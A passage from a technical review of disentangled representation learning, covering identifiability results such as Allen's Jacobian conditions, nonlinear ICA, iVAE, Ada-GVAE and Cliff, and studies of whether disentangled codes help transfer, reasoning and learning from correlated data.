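Michlo and colleagues instead designed a dataset, XYSquares, by hand. Each image contains three coloured squares, each 8 pixels wide, which move on a grid in steps of 8 pixels. A square's possible positions never overlap, so the pixel error between any two is the same whether they are adjacent or at opposite edges. A person would describe the images by the squares' coordinates, but the reconstruction loss contains no information about which positions are close.

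Beta-VAEs scored very poorly on XYSquares, and so did Ada-GVAE, which gets extra supervision from pairs of images that share some factors. Scores improved when Michlo and colleagues made the grid steps smaller, so that squares in neighbouring positions overlapped. This fits the 2016 finding that larger gaps between factor values hurt disentangling. Scores also rose sharply when the researchers kept the original images but added a second reconstruction term that compares blurred versions of the input and output, in which nearby squares overlap.

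VAEs therefore score well on the standard benchmarks partly because the designers chose factors, such as position, size and colour, that mostly change the pixels gradually and in different directions. Michlo and colleagues go further and call disentangling in VAEs largely accidental. That seems too strong if it means that the method contributes nothing, since removing the diagonal posterior eliminates disentangling on the same images. But there is little reason to expect a VAE to find the factors people care about in data where those factors don't dominate the local pixel differences.

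### Allen's definition

Orthogonal columns are a geometric property of the decoder, while researchers usually describe disentangling in terms of independent factors. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, connected the two. The images that a decoder g can produce, before any pixel noise, form a curved surface in pixel space with as many dimensions as the code. The decoder spreads the prior over this surface, more thinly where it stretches the latent space more. If s_j(z) are the singular values of the Jacobian at z, the density on the surface is

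p(g(z)) = ∏ p_j(z_j) / s_j(z).

Allen calls the density disentangled if it is a product of independent one-dimensional densities, each along the path that the image follows when one latent moves. Allen proved that, for decoders that are smooth almost everywhere, this holds if and only if the Jacobian meets two conditions at almost every point:

- **C1:** its columns are orthogonal, so that the latent axes are the directions of the singular values.
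- **C2:** each singular value s_j depends only on its own latent z_j.

The code (x, y) for the blob satisfies both C1 and C2. For the ball on the field, distance and angle satisfy C1 but not C2, because the same change in angle moves the ball further when it is farther from the centre.

C2 also excludes some codes that most researchers would call disentangled. For example, a code might have separate latents for the position and size of a white square with slightly soft edges. Moving the square horizontally or vertically changes pixels only along two opposite edges. If the square is twice as wide, those edges are twice as long, and the column for position is √2 times as long. The singular value for position therefore depends on size, and the code fails C2. The same problem arises in dSprites, so Allen's theorem describes a stricter property than the usual scores measure.

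### From an average to a single point

Rolínek and colleagues had relied on a local approximation to link the noise to the Jacobian. Allen replaced it with an exact identity. If Σ is the best Gaussian noise covariance for an image and v is the assumed pixel variance, then

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βv) · E[JᵀJ − H],

where E averages over the noisy codes for that image, and H combines the decoder's second derivatives with the reconstruction error. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the dot products between columns, so JᵀJ is diagonal exactly when the columns are orthogonal. If Σ is diagonal, the average on the right must be diagonal too.

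This is weaker than C1 and C2, because the dot products could be positive at some codes and negative at others, or could cancel against H. Allen therefore adds an assumption, P1, that JᵀJ and H are each diagonal at every point near the encoder's mean. Nobody has proved that training leads to P1, but if it holds, C1 follows exactly in that region and C2 follows to a first approximation.

Another gap is that the identity is exact only if the model can choose any covariance. If the model is restricted to diagonal covariances, the best noise levels match only the diagonal entries. In the rotated linear example, JᵀJ has 5s on the diagonal and −4s off it. The best diagonal noise matches the 5s and leaves the −4s in place. They disappear only if the decoder also changes, and the extra noise penalty that Rolínek and colleagues identified encourages that change. Allen therefore claims only that diagonal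 posteriors encourage C1 and C2 on average, and suggests that this inexact link may explain why VAEs disentangle so unreliably.

Simon and colleagues partly rely on a 2022 proof by Reizinger and colleagues that VAEs favour orthogonal columns. Allen argues that this proof is invalid, because one step assumes that a² − b² is never larger than (a − b)². That assumption fails for a = 3 and b = 2, where a² − b² is 5 and (a − b)² is 1. The experiments with full covariances don't depend on that proof.

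The identity also suggests how β works. Raising β widens the encoder's noise, so the averages cover a larger region of the latent space and the regions for neighbouring images overlap more. The decoder then has to satisfy more constraints at once. Allen tested this by lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training on dSprites, which gave good disentangling and sharp images. Keeping β at 0.001 throughout gave sharp images but poor disentangling. Burgess and colleagues' capacity annealing also starts with a tight constraint and relaxes it.

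In Allen's other experiments on dSprites, when the posterior was diagonal, disentangling generally improved and both JᵀJ and H generally became more diagonal as β rose. There was no clear trend when the posterior was not diagonal. The effect was stronger for JᵀJ than for H. On celebrity photographs, JᵀJ was visibly diagonal among the latents in use, but H had little structure. The evidence is therefore better for C1 than for C2, which depends on the second derivatives.

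### When the axes are unique

Allen proved that a code satisfying C1 and C2 is unique, up to the order and signs of the latents, if the true generating process also satisfies C1 and C2, the model matches the density of the data, and the log-density curves by a different amount along each factor. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which allows any decoder. The curvature condition fails for a blob spread evenly over a square, because the log-density there has zero curvature in every direction.

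Simon and colleagues proved a result without this condition. Their result also allows the factors to be dependent, so it could apply to correlated properties such as altitude and temperature. It requires orthogonal columns, some further restrictions on how their directions vary, and a bounded range of factor values in which every combination can occur. The further restrictions are necessary in some form, because earlier work cited by Allen had shown that orthogonal columns alone do not determine the factors.

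The theorem requires that every combination can occur, which limits its use for compositional generalisation. A recombination-to-range test deliberately breaks this requirement, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a model which fits the training data has found the right axes, even if its decoder has perfectly orthogonal columns.

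## Recovering factors with extra information or assumptions, 2019 to 2025

The impossibility theorem applies to single images drawn independently, with no restriction on the decoder. Some researchers responded by adding information about each image, such as the time of recording or a second image that shares some of its factors, and others by making stronger assumptions about how the factors vary. The first proofs that the factors could then be recovered came from independent component analysis, where the same obstacle had been known for decades.

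### Why nonlinear independent component analysis fails

Nonlinear independent component analysis assumes that an unknown smooth, invertible function f turns independent sources s into the observations, x = f(s). The aim is to recover the sources from x alone. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the difficulty to a construction that Darmois published in 1952:

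1. Take any function w of the observations as the first component.
2. Among all cases with the same w, rank another variable from lowest to highest, and take the rank (from 0 to 1) as the second component.

The rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w, so the two components are independent.

For example, suppose the blob's position (x, y) is uniformly distributed over the unit square, and choose w = x + y. When w is below 1, x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to w, so its rank among those values is x/w. For a blob at (0.2, 0.6), the code (w, x/w) is (0.8, 0.25), and for a blob at (0.3, 0.6) it is (0.9, 0.33). Moving the blob horizontally changes both numbers, even though they are statistically independent. Almost any other choice of w would also give two independent components, so we can't identify the true ones from independence alone.

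Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised this construction in 1999. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the construction gives independent components even if the true sources were dependent, so independent latents are not evidence that the underlying factors are independent.

### How a side variable helps

The construction assumes that all observations come independently from one distribution. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, dropped that assumption by adding an observed side variable u. It could be the time, the previous frame of a video, a class label or the sound that accompanies an image. The sources must depend on u but be independent of one another once u is known:

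ln p(s|u) = Σ q_i(s_i, u).

For example, suppose the true factors x and y are independent Gaussians, each with variance 1 in the first half of a recording. The entries of the rotated code (x+y, x−y) are then also independent in that half. In the second half, the variance of x rises to 4, and the rotated entries have a correlation of 0.6. Only the true code (x, y) has independent entries in both halves, so a learner that knows which half each image came from can reject the rotated code.

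Not every change rules out the rotation. The rotated entries stay independent in both halves if only the mean of x shifts, or if both variances rise to 4. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore require u to have strong and varied effects. For n sources, their main theorem needs at least 2n + 1 values of u whose effects are not combinations of one another, so five sources need at least 11 values.

Their training method shuffles the values of u among the observations and trains a network to tell real pairs (x, u) from shuffled ones. The network's score is a sum with one term for each learned feature of x. Given unlimited data, these features match the sources, up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each. When u is the previous observation, the method is permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which Zietlow and colleagues' altered images did not affect.

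### The identifiable VAE

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) added the side variable u to the VAE. Its identifiable VAE (iVAE) replaces the fixed prior p(z) with p(z|u), whose parameters a network computes from u, and also gives u to the encoder. Training is otherwise the same as for an ordinary VAE.

The proof compares the log-density of the same observation under different values of u. Each log-density includes a term for how much the decoder stretches space at that point. This term does not depend on u, so subtracting one log-density from another cancels it. The difference is a sum with one function per factor, weighted by amounts that depend on u. With enough values of u, these equations determine the functions up to a linear mixture, and further conditions remove the mixture. If u controls k parameters of each factor's distribution,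 the proof needs nk + 1 suitable values of u. Gaussian factors remain mixed if only their means depend on u, as in the example above.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial data with five sources, 40 time segments and 1,000 samples per segment. The distributions of the sources changed between segments, a neural network mixed the sources, and u was the segment number. The iVAE's estimates had a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) above 0.95 with the true sources, while an ordinary VAE, a beta-VAE and a beta-TCVAE all failed to recover them well. Because the data were generated to meet the theorem's assumptions, the test shows that the iVAE can use a good side variable, but not that such a variable is usually available.

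According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the guarantee also requires infinite data, an infinitely flexible model, a globally optimal solution, and an encoder that can express the true posterior. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed a proof for discrete observations too, but withdrew it after finding an error.

The side variable u has to affect every factor one wants to recover. A class label that determines only an object's shape does not help to separate its horizontal and vertical positions. One can check whether the images differ between values of u, but not directly whether the hidden factors are independent given u. Training several models and comparing their latents provides a partial test. If the conditions hold and the models fit perfectly, the latents must agree up to order and rescaling, so disagreement means that a condition fails or a model fits imperfectly. Agreement is weaker evidence,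 as with UDR, because the models may share the same wrong code.

### Learning from pairs of images

A side variable such as a class label requires annotation. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) instead used pairs of images that share some factors, such as two nearby frames of a video. The training data does not specify which factors the two images share.

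Their theorem assumes independent, continuous factors, a smooth and invertible generating process, and a known number of changed factors, k. If every pair shares the same factors, the pairs can separate only the shared group from the changed group. If the shared set varies, the overlaps between sets isolate single factors. For example, if some pairs share horizontal position and size while others share horizontal position and colour, horizontal position is the only factor in both sets. The pairs cannot separate two factors that always change together.

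The practical method, Ada-GVAE, also estimates k. For each pair it does the following:

1. Encode both images, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for every latent.
2. For each latent i, compute the KL divergence δ_i between the two images' distributions.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest δ_i, and treat latents below it as shared.
4. Replace the two distributions of each shared latent with one that has their average mean and average variance.
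5. Decode both images from the resulting codes, and train with the usual beta-VAE loss on each.

Suppose a model has four latents, and every standard deviation is 0.2. Each δ_i is then the squared difference between the means divided by 0.08. In the second image, the object has moved to the right:

| Latent | Mean, image 1 | Mean, image 2 | δ | Values passed to the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
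| Horizontal position | 0.50 | 1.30 | 8.00 | 0.50 and 1.30 |
| Vertical position | −1.00 | −0.96 | 0.02 | −0.98 for both |
| Size | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.32 for both |
| Colour | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.76 for both |

The threshold is 4.01, so the method averages the last three latents. (The decoder also receives the usual noise, which the table leaves out.)

Averaging penalises entangled codes. Suppose the object moves from (0.5, −1) to (1.3, −1), and the model stores its position as (x+y, x−y). Both latents change by 0.8. With the number of changed factors set to one, the method would have to average one of these latents. Averaging the second would put the object at (0.7, −1.2) in one image and (1.1, −0.8) in the other, so both reconstructions would be wrong.

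The threshold is less strict. Here it would average neither latent, because both changed equally. It can also miss real changes. If the size latent in the table had changed by 0.4, its δ would be 2, and the method would wrongly average it. Locatello and colleagues state that the rule always finds the right number of changes when the encoder is disentangled, but this example is an exception.

### Results from pairs, and choosing a model

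Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs from five datasets and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. The two examples in each pair differed in at least one factor and shared at least one. The table gives median scores when the number of changed factors varied randomly from pair to pair. For each dataset and score, it shows the unsupervised method with the highest median.

| Dataset | DCI disentanglement: best unsupervised | Ada-GVAE | MIG: best unsupervised | Ada-GVAE |
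|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| MPI3D (real robot arm) | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The gains are large on Shapes3D but small on SmallNORB, and on the robot arm they depend on which score is used. The comparison also favours Ada-GVAE somewhat, because Locatello and colleagues selected its models by their training results but did not select among the unsupervised models. When they used labels to pick the best unsupervised models, Ada-GVAE was still competitive.

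Disentanglement was best when only one factor changed, and declined as more did. Telling the model which factor had changed generally helped if that was the only change, but hurt if others had changed too. In most cases β = 1 worked best, so the pairs largely replaced the heavy KL penalty, but the method keeps the VAE's diagonal posterior and therefore some of its bias. Ada-GVAE's poor scores on Michlo and colleagues' XYSquares images also suggest that pairs alone are not enough.

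The result on model selection may be more important. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues found no way to recognise a good unsupervised run without labels. When models were trained on pairs, those with a lower reconstruction loss tended to be better disentangled, because averaging damages an entangled code more. A user can therefore train many models and keep the one that reconstructs pairs best.

However, Locatello and colleagues built the pairs from the known factors, even for the photographs of the robot arm. For ordinary video, one would need to know that only a few factors change between frames and that each sometimes changes without the others. A camera that turns while objects move could break the first condition. An informal check is whether the values of δ in a trained model form one group near zero and another that is clearly higher. If they do not, the division into shared and changed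 latents is doubtful.

### Sparse changes over time

Klindt and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, also used successive frames, but did not sort factors into shared and changed. They assumed that changes are sparse, so that most factors barely change from one frame to the next while a few change a lot. They proved that, under this assumption, the factors can be recovered up to their order and signs, a stronger result than recovery up to an arbitrary rescaling. Their implementation is called SlowVAE.

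Sparse changes help identify the factors' axes because the total absolute change is smaller when the code is aligned with those axes. A move of length 1 along one factor gives a total of 1 in an aligned code, but 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 1.41 in a code rotated by 45 degrees. If changes were Gaussian, the total squared change would matter instead, and it is 1 in both codes.

This assumption is easier to test than most, because researchers can track labelled objects in video and measure how their properties change. Klindt and colleagues found highly sparse changes in natural scenes, and built two benchmarks, Natural Sprites and KITTI Masks, to bring tests closer to such data. But sparse changes in an object's position do not guarantee sparse changes in every other factor. SlowVAE also did badly on Zietlow and colleagues' altered Shapes3D images, despite its identifiability proof.

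### Assumptions about the factors themselves

The remaining methods use single images and assume more about the factors. A plausible assumption may still be too weak to recover them. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* considers the case where some factors cause others, and each effect is a function of its causes plus independent noise, as in s₂ = h(s₁) + n₂. If each latent already corresponds to one factor, this assumption fixes the latent for the effect up to shift and scale. But the code (s₁, s₂ − h(s₁)) also satisfies the assumption, because its second entry is the noise n₂, which is independent of s₁ and has no causal link to it.

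Another approach is to quantise the code, restricting each latent to a limited set of values. Hsu and colleagues proposed this for disentangling in 2023, and in 2024 combined it with pressure for latents to be independent and to interact little in the decoder. Quantisation could help by preventing a latent from storing some mixtures of factors. For example, if x and y each take four values, x+y takes seven, so a latent limited to four values cannot store it. Quantisation alone is not enough, because a network could assign the 16 combinations of x and y to the 16 codes of two such latents in any order.

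Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, instead looked for natural boundaries in the data. For example, objects might be common in the left part of a scene and rare in the right, with a sudden change at one horizontal position, whatever the objects' height or size. The density of the factors then jumps at that position. A smooth, invertible generating process preserves the jump, though it can bend the boundary. A learner can therefore search for a code in which all such boundaries are straight and parallel to the axes.

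In 2024, the same group proved that this is enough to recover quantised factors if every factor has at least one jump and the jumps form a suitable grid. The code then determines which interval each factor falls in, up to the order of the factors and the direction of each axis, but not the exact value within the interval. The theorem allows the factors to be correlated and does not require every combination of values to occur.

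### Cliff and its tests

Barin Pacela and colleagues' method, Cliff, turns this principle into a training loss. It estimates the density of each latent, and of each pair of latents, by placing a small Gaussian around every code in a batch. This smoothing turns jumps into steep slopes, or cliffs. The loss has three terms:

- The first is low when the steep parts of each latent's density are concentrated at a few points. A diagonal cliff scores badly because it blurs when projected onto either axis.
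- The second is low when the cliffs in one latent stay in the same place as another latent changes. This also discourages two latents from storing the same factor.
- The third keeps each latent's distribution close to uniform, which stops the codes from collapsing to a few points.

Barin Pacela and colleagues compared Cliff with methods that encourage every combination of latent values to occur (the "factorised support" column) and with one other method in two of the tests:

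| Test | Score | Cliff | Factorised support | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial factors | MCC | 0.94 | 0.92 | not reported |
| Positions of two balls in an image | MCC | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.38 (additive decoder) |
| Shapes3D | DCI disentanglement | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 (beta-VAE) |

An additive decoder draws parts of the image separately and adds them together, which works poorly when the balls overlap.

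The evidence for Cliff is modest. In the second and third tests, its lead over factorised support is less than two standard errors, with ten runs per method. The score for the balls is only 0.71 even though the designers gave every coordinate clear jumps. In the first test, the first term had a weight of zero in the reported runs, so they provide no evidence that this term helps.

For Shapes3D, Barin Pacela and colleagues chose the settings using the disentanglement score, which requires labels to compute. Cliff also has more settings to tune than the methods it was compared with. The factors in Shapes3D take evenly spaced values and have no obvious natural boundaries, so any cliffs come largely from the grid of values and the smoothing. In the paper's example images, one latent still changed several properties at once.

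It is also hard to check whether a new dataset has suitable jumps. They should appear in the density of the images, but estimating a density over thousands of pixels is impractical, and Cliff searches for them only after an encoder has reduced each image to a few latents. With limited data, a jump is hard to distinguish from a steep but continuous slope, which the theorem does not cover.

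## First tests of usefulness: transfer, reasoning and correlated data, 2017 to 2022

The 12,000-model study did not find that disentangled codes reliably reduce the number of labelled examples a model needs, but it tested only simple classification. Other researchers tested harder tasks and often found a benefit. In most of these experiments, the researchers train an encoder on images, freeze it, and then train a second model (the downstream learner) to do a task using the encoder's codes.

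A benefit in such an experiment has at least three possible explanations. The code may help because it is disentangled, or because it holds more of the information the task needs, for instance if the competing encoder lost the blob's vertical position. The third possibility is that the downstream learner is too weak to unmix an entangled code. A decision tree, for example, compares one latent at a time with a threshold. Given the code (x, y), it can separate the left half of the image from the right with one split, but given (x+y, x−y) it has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase of splits. A linear classifier handles both codes equally well, so if the learner's weakness explains the benefit, switching to a better learner would help as much as improving the code.

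### DARLA: moving an agent to a new setting

Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, built a reinforcement learning agent in three stages:

1. A beta-VAE learns from unlabelled frames of the environment.
2. With the encoder frozen, a standard algorithm learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from the codes.
3. The agent acts in a changed environment without further training.

One task took place in DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment. The agent earned a point for each can or balloon it picked up and lost one for each hat or cake. Cans and hats appeared only in a green room during policy training, and only in a pink one during testing. The encoder had already seen every object in both rooms, so the test combinations were new only to the policy. In the other task, a robotic arm reached for an object. The tests used new camera angles and object colours in simulation, and then a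 real arm.

Higgins and colleagues compared this agent with versions whose encoder, trained on the same images, was either an entangled beta-VAE (one with a lower β) or an ordinary denoising autoencoder. The disentangled encoder transferred best in most cases. Its median improvement over the standard agents was 2.7-fold across tasks and algorithms. They also trained encoders with various values of β for one DeepMind Lab agent, and the agent's success after the move correlated at 0.6 with the encoder's disentanglement.

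Extra information does not explain this result, because on the arm task the disentangled encoder used 8 of its 32 latents and the entangled one used all 32. But changing β alters both how much information a code holds and how that information is arranged, so the disentangled code may have helped partly by discarding details to which the policy would otherwise have overfitted. The experiment also did not rule out a weak learner as an explanation. The agent behind the 0.6 correlation chooses actions by looking up the most similar codes in its memory, and it cannot learn to reweight or unmix the latents.

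Freezing the encoder also affected transfer. When the encoder kept learning during the second stage, A3C transferred significantly worse on every task, but DQN did very well. Higgins and colleagues did not explain the difference. Frozen encoders are not always better. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that most pretrained encoders did worse under changed conditions than encoders trained from scratch on the task, but it did not compare degrees of disentanglement.

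### SCAN: recombining concepts by name

Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues (2017), in *SCAN*, attached symbols to a beta-VAE's latents. Each image showed one of three objects in a room, and the object, wall and floor could each be any of 16 colours. A second network turned a symbol such as "white suitcase" into a separate normal distribution for each latent. Training on example images made the distributions narrow for latents that encoded properties the examples shared, and wide for the rest. For "cyan wall", the number of latents with narrow distributions fell from six to four to two as the examples became more varied, leaving only those that encoded the wall's hue and brightness.

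The network learnt from 133 of 18,883 possible concepts, with ten images each. Another module learnt three operators for combining concepts: AND, IN COMMON (what two concepts share) and IGNORE (one concept minus another). Higgins and colleagues then asked for images of 50 new concepts, either by giving the symbols directly or by applying the operators to known concepts. They checked the images with a trained classifier. The table gives the accuracy for beta-VAEs with different values of β, and for JMVAE, an existing model that learns a joint code for images and symbols.

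| Visual code | Training concepts | New concepts, by symbol | New concepts, by operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 53 (disentangled) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| β = 20 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| β = 1 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| JMVAE | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

SCAN's design almost guarantees these large differences. It describes a concept with a separate distribution for each latent, and its operators also process one latent at a time. If a latent mixes object colour with wall colour, these separate distributions cannot express "white object, any wall". The entangled codes accordingly did worse even on the training concepts. SCAN demonstrates well what one can build on a disentangled code, but it does not show whether a more flexible learner would need one.

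### Abstract reasoning puzzles

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, used a more capable learner. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the learner had to choose among six candidates. In every row, one to three factors stayed constant, such as wall colour or object size. The learner had to work out which factors these were from the two complete rows, then apply the rule to the third.

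They trained 360 encoders on modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D, using the beta-VAE and its main variants. For each encoder they trained ten relation networks, 3,600 in all. These networks compare the codes of all pairs of panels in a puzzle. Every training step used 32 new puzzles, so no network could succeed by memorising puzzles.

Networks with more disentangled codes were clearly more accurate up to about 20,000 training steps. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores predicted accuracy best, DCI disentanglement slightly less well, and MIG and SAP only weakly. This fits the view that sharing a latent between factors does more harm than spreading a factor over several latents. By 100,000 steps, the correlation between disentanglement and accuracy had mostly disappeared. Disentanglement therefore helped networks learn faster, although the "few samples" seen by 20,000 steps were still 640,000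 puzzles.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues used the encoder's reconstruction error to control for how much information its code kept. Early in training, reconstruction error predicted accuracy much less well than disentanglement did, but late in training it predicted accuracy better. This would be expected if the networks needed time to unmix entangled codes, after which only missing information limited their accuracy. The control is crude, however, because a factor that changes few pixels can be lost from the code with little effect on reconstruction error. Locatello and colleagues repeated the Shapes3D test with Ada-GVAE encoders and found that a low training loss was associated with better reasoning, again only when the networks had seen few puzzles.

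Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, later disputed the explanation. Across several datasets, training methods and downstream networks, they found that this kind of reasoning did not require separate latents for separate factors. Informativeness, meaning how much a code reveals about the factors, predicted performance better than disentanglement did. Because the two usually rise together, they argue that informativeness accounts for the earlier positive results.

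*Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) makes the related geometric argument that a factored code, despite low disentanglement scores, can serve common tasks as well as a disentangled one. If so, the earlier studies may have credited alignment with single latents for a benefit that any factored code would give.

### Robot scenes and changed conditions

The puzzles used simple scenes with independent factors. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) instead used images of a cube and a robot finger with three joints. Each scene is described by seven factors, which are not fully independent because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. The dataset has a million simulated images and 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

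"On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings" (2021) trained 1,080 beta-VAEs on images of a robot finger and a cube, using a larger network than earlier studies used. Some models were trained on single images and others on pairs that differed in one factor. Only training on pairs gave fully disentangled codes, and 29% of those models scored above 0.99 on DCI disentanglement. For each encoder, the study then trained predictors of the finger's joint angles and the cube's pose on images with certain cube colours, and tested them on other colours.

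The results depended on whether the encoder already knew the test colours:

| Test images | Boosted trees | Small neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Colours new to the predictor only | Strong benefit from disentangling | Mild benefit, mostly at very high disentanglement |
| Colours new to the encoder too | Weaker benefit | Little benefit |
| Photographs of the real robot | Minor benefit at best | Minor benefit at best |

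Dittadi and colleagues expected the gap between the two predictors, because trees split on one latent at a time while neural networks can unmix latents. Trees also have an advantage on this test. If all the training cubes are red, a latent that encodes only colour barely varies, so splitting on it doesn't help a tree fit the data. If the tree doesn't split on that latent, a new colour leaves its prediction unchanged. A neural network starts with random weights on every latent, and training on red cubes does little to remove the weights on colour. A disentangled code may therefore help only predictors that ignore irrelevant latents.

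When the images differed in kind from those the encoder was trained on, adding noise to the training images helped much more than disentangling did. With this noise, predictors located the cube in real photographs to within 5% of its range along each axis. Transfer may be easier with simpler images. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) found that an encoder trained on coloured dSprites could still be used to classify the floor and wall colours in Shapes3D, even from a single latent.

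The group then tested control instead of prediction. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2021), Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues trained 240 encoders (half beta-VAEs, half Ada-GVAEs) and 11,520 policies for reaching a cube or pushing it to a target. They trained the policies with four cube colours, then tested them with new colours, with a sphere in place of the cube, and on the real robot.

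Träuble and colleagues controlled for two of the three explanations. Some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with success at reaching cubes in colours that the encoder had seen in training but the policy had not. To adjust for how much information each encoder captured about the factors, they measured how accurately a small neural network could read the factors from it, then predicted its reward from the five encoders with the most similar accuracy. After they subtracted this prediction from the actual reward, no correlation with disentanglement remained. They also repeated every experiment with a penalty on the weights in the policy's first layer, to encourage the policy to ignore latents it did not need. Policies then generalised better overall, but how well they generalised still had no clear link with disentanglement.

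The adjustment could hide a real effect, because if disentangling helps a small network extract the factors, subtracting that network's accuracy removes part of the benefit along with the confounder. Randomly rotating a disentangled code would be a cleaner control, because it mixes the latents but preserves all the information. The result is still evidence against a large benefit from disentangling itself, and it contrasts with DARLA's result.

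Many policies transferred well regardless of how disentangled their representations were. The best predictor of a policy's success was a direct test of how accurately simple models predicted the factors under the same change in conditions. Träuble and colleagues used this test to select 50 policies. Without any training on the real robot, about 80% of them brought its finger within 5 cm of a green or blue cube.

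### Correlated factors

Most of the benchmark datasets contain every combination of factor values equally often, but real data rarely do. Tall people tend to have long feet, for instance, although we can imagine either property changing alone. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that when factors are correlated in this way, the VAE's objective favours entangled representations. The prior treats latents as independent, so a model with separate latents for height and foot length also generates combinations that the data lack. To match the data exactly, the model has to entangle the two factors in its code.

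Suppose the blob's x and y are Gaussian with equal spread and a correlation of 0.9. The code (x, y) then lowers the best achievable log-likelihood by 0.83 nats per image. The rotated code (x+y, x−y), suitably rescaled, has independent entries and loses nothing. The entangled code therefore fits the data better, whereas the two codes would fit equally well if the factors were independent.

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to see whether the VAE's other biases could overcome this. In each dataset they made one factor follow another along a line, with a spread σ measured relative to the factor's range. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The table shows how entangled the correlated pair was in models trained without labels, with the median for the other pairs in brackets.

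| Correlated factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two directions of arm movement | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and modest elsewhere. Under strong correlation, the Shapes3D models typically used one latent for movement along the correlation line and another for departures from it. If the two factors were people's height and foot length, these latents would be "overall size" and "long feet for one's height". Disentanglement scores averaged over all factors can miss this entanglement because it affects only one pair. It matters most when the correlation no longer holds in later data,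 or when one of the two factors is a protected attribute such as sex. In the second case, a decision based on the other factor's latents also depends on the protected attribute. The study's unfairness score rose with the strength of the correlation.

Träuble and colleagues found that a few labels could remove much of the entanglement. They fitted a linear regression from the two entangled latents to the true factors and replaced the latents with its predictions. With 100 labelled images, the Shapes3D score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels hardly helped further. A linear map was enough because the latents were still a nearly linear mixture of the two factors, so a linear downstream learner could also have separated them. The method failed when the correlation affected more than two latents or a factor had no natural order, though a nonlinear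 map could help in such cases.

Training on pairs of images worked even better. Ada-GVAE models trained on pairs that differed in one factor often reached perfect DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D, however strong the correlation. The pairs preserved the correlation, so when two images differed in a correlated factor, the difference was usually small. But such pairs can be impossible to collect for attributes like a person's sex.

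Even with full labels, correlated factors remain a problem if the training method requires independent latents. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that when two factors are correlated, accurate codes for them must be correlated too, so minimising the information they share makes the codes less accurate. The paper instead proposes training for conditional independence, which means that one part of the code gives no further information about another once the relevant factor is known. Codes trained this way remained reliable when the correlation changed.

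An entangled code did not always prevent a model from recombining factors either. One of the Shapes3D models could reconstruct images with combinations of size and viewing angle that never appeared in training, and the codes for these images extended the regular grid formed by the codes for the training images. This evidence comes from a few examples, and systematic tests on held-out combinations came later.

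*Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) examines how the variety of training data affects a network's codes. Training with more colours raised DCI disentanglement and completeness in the codes used to predict shape, but lowered both in the codes used to predict colour.

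## Tests on unseen combinations of known factors, 2021 to 2024

A change to the decoder produced an early success with held-out combinations. An ordinary image decoder enlarges the latent code in stages, and its filters get no direct information about their position in the image. In *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) instead copied the whole code to every pixel, added the pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and applied the same filters everywhere. To place a circle, this decoder mainly has to compare each pixel's coordinates with the position in the code.

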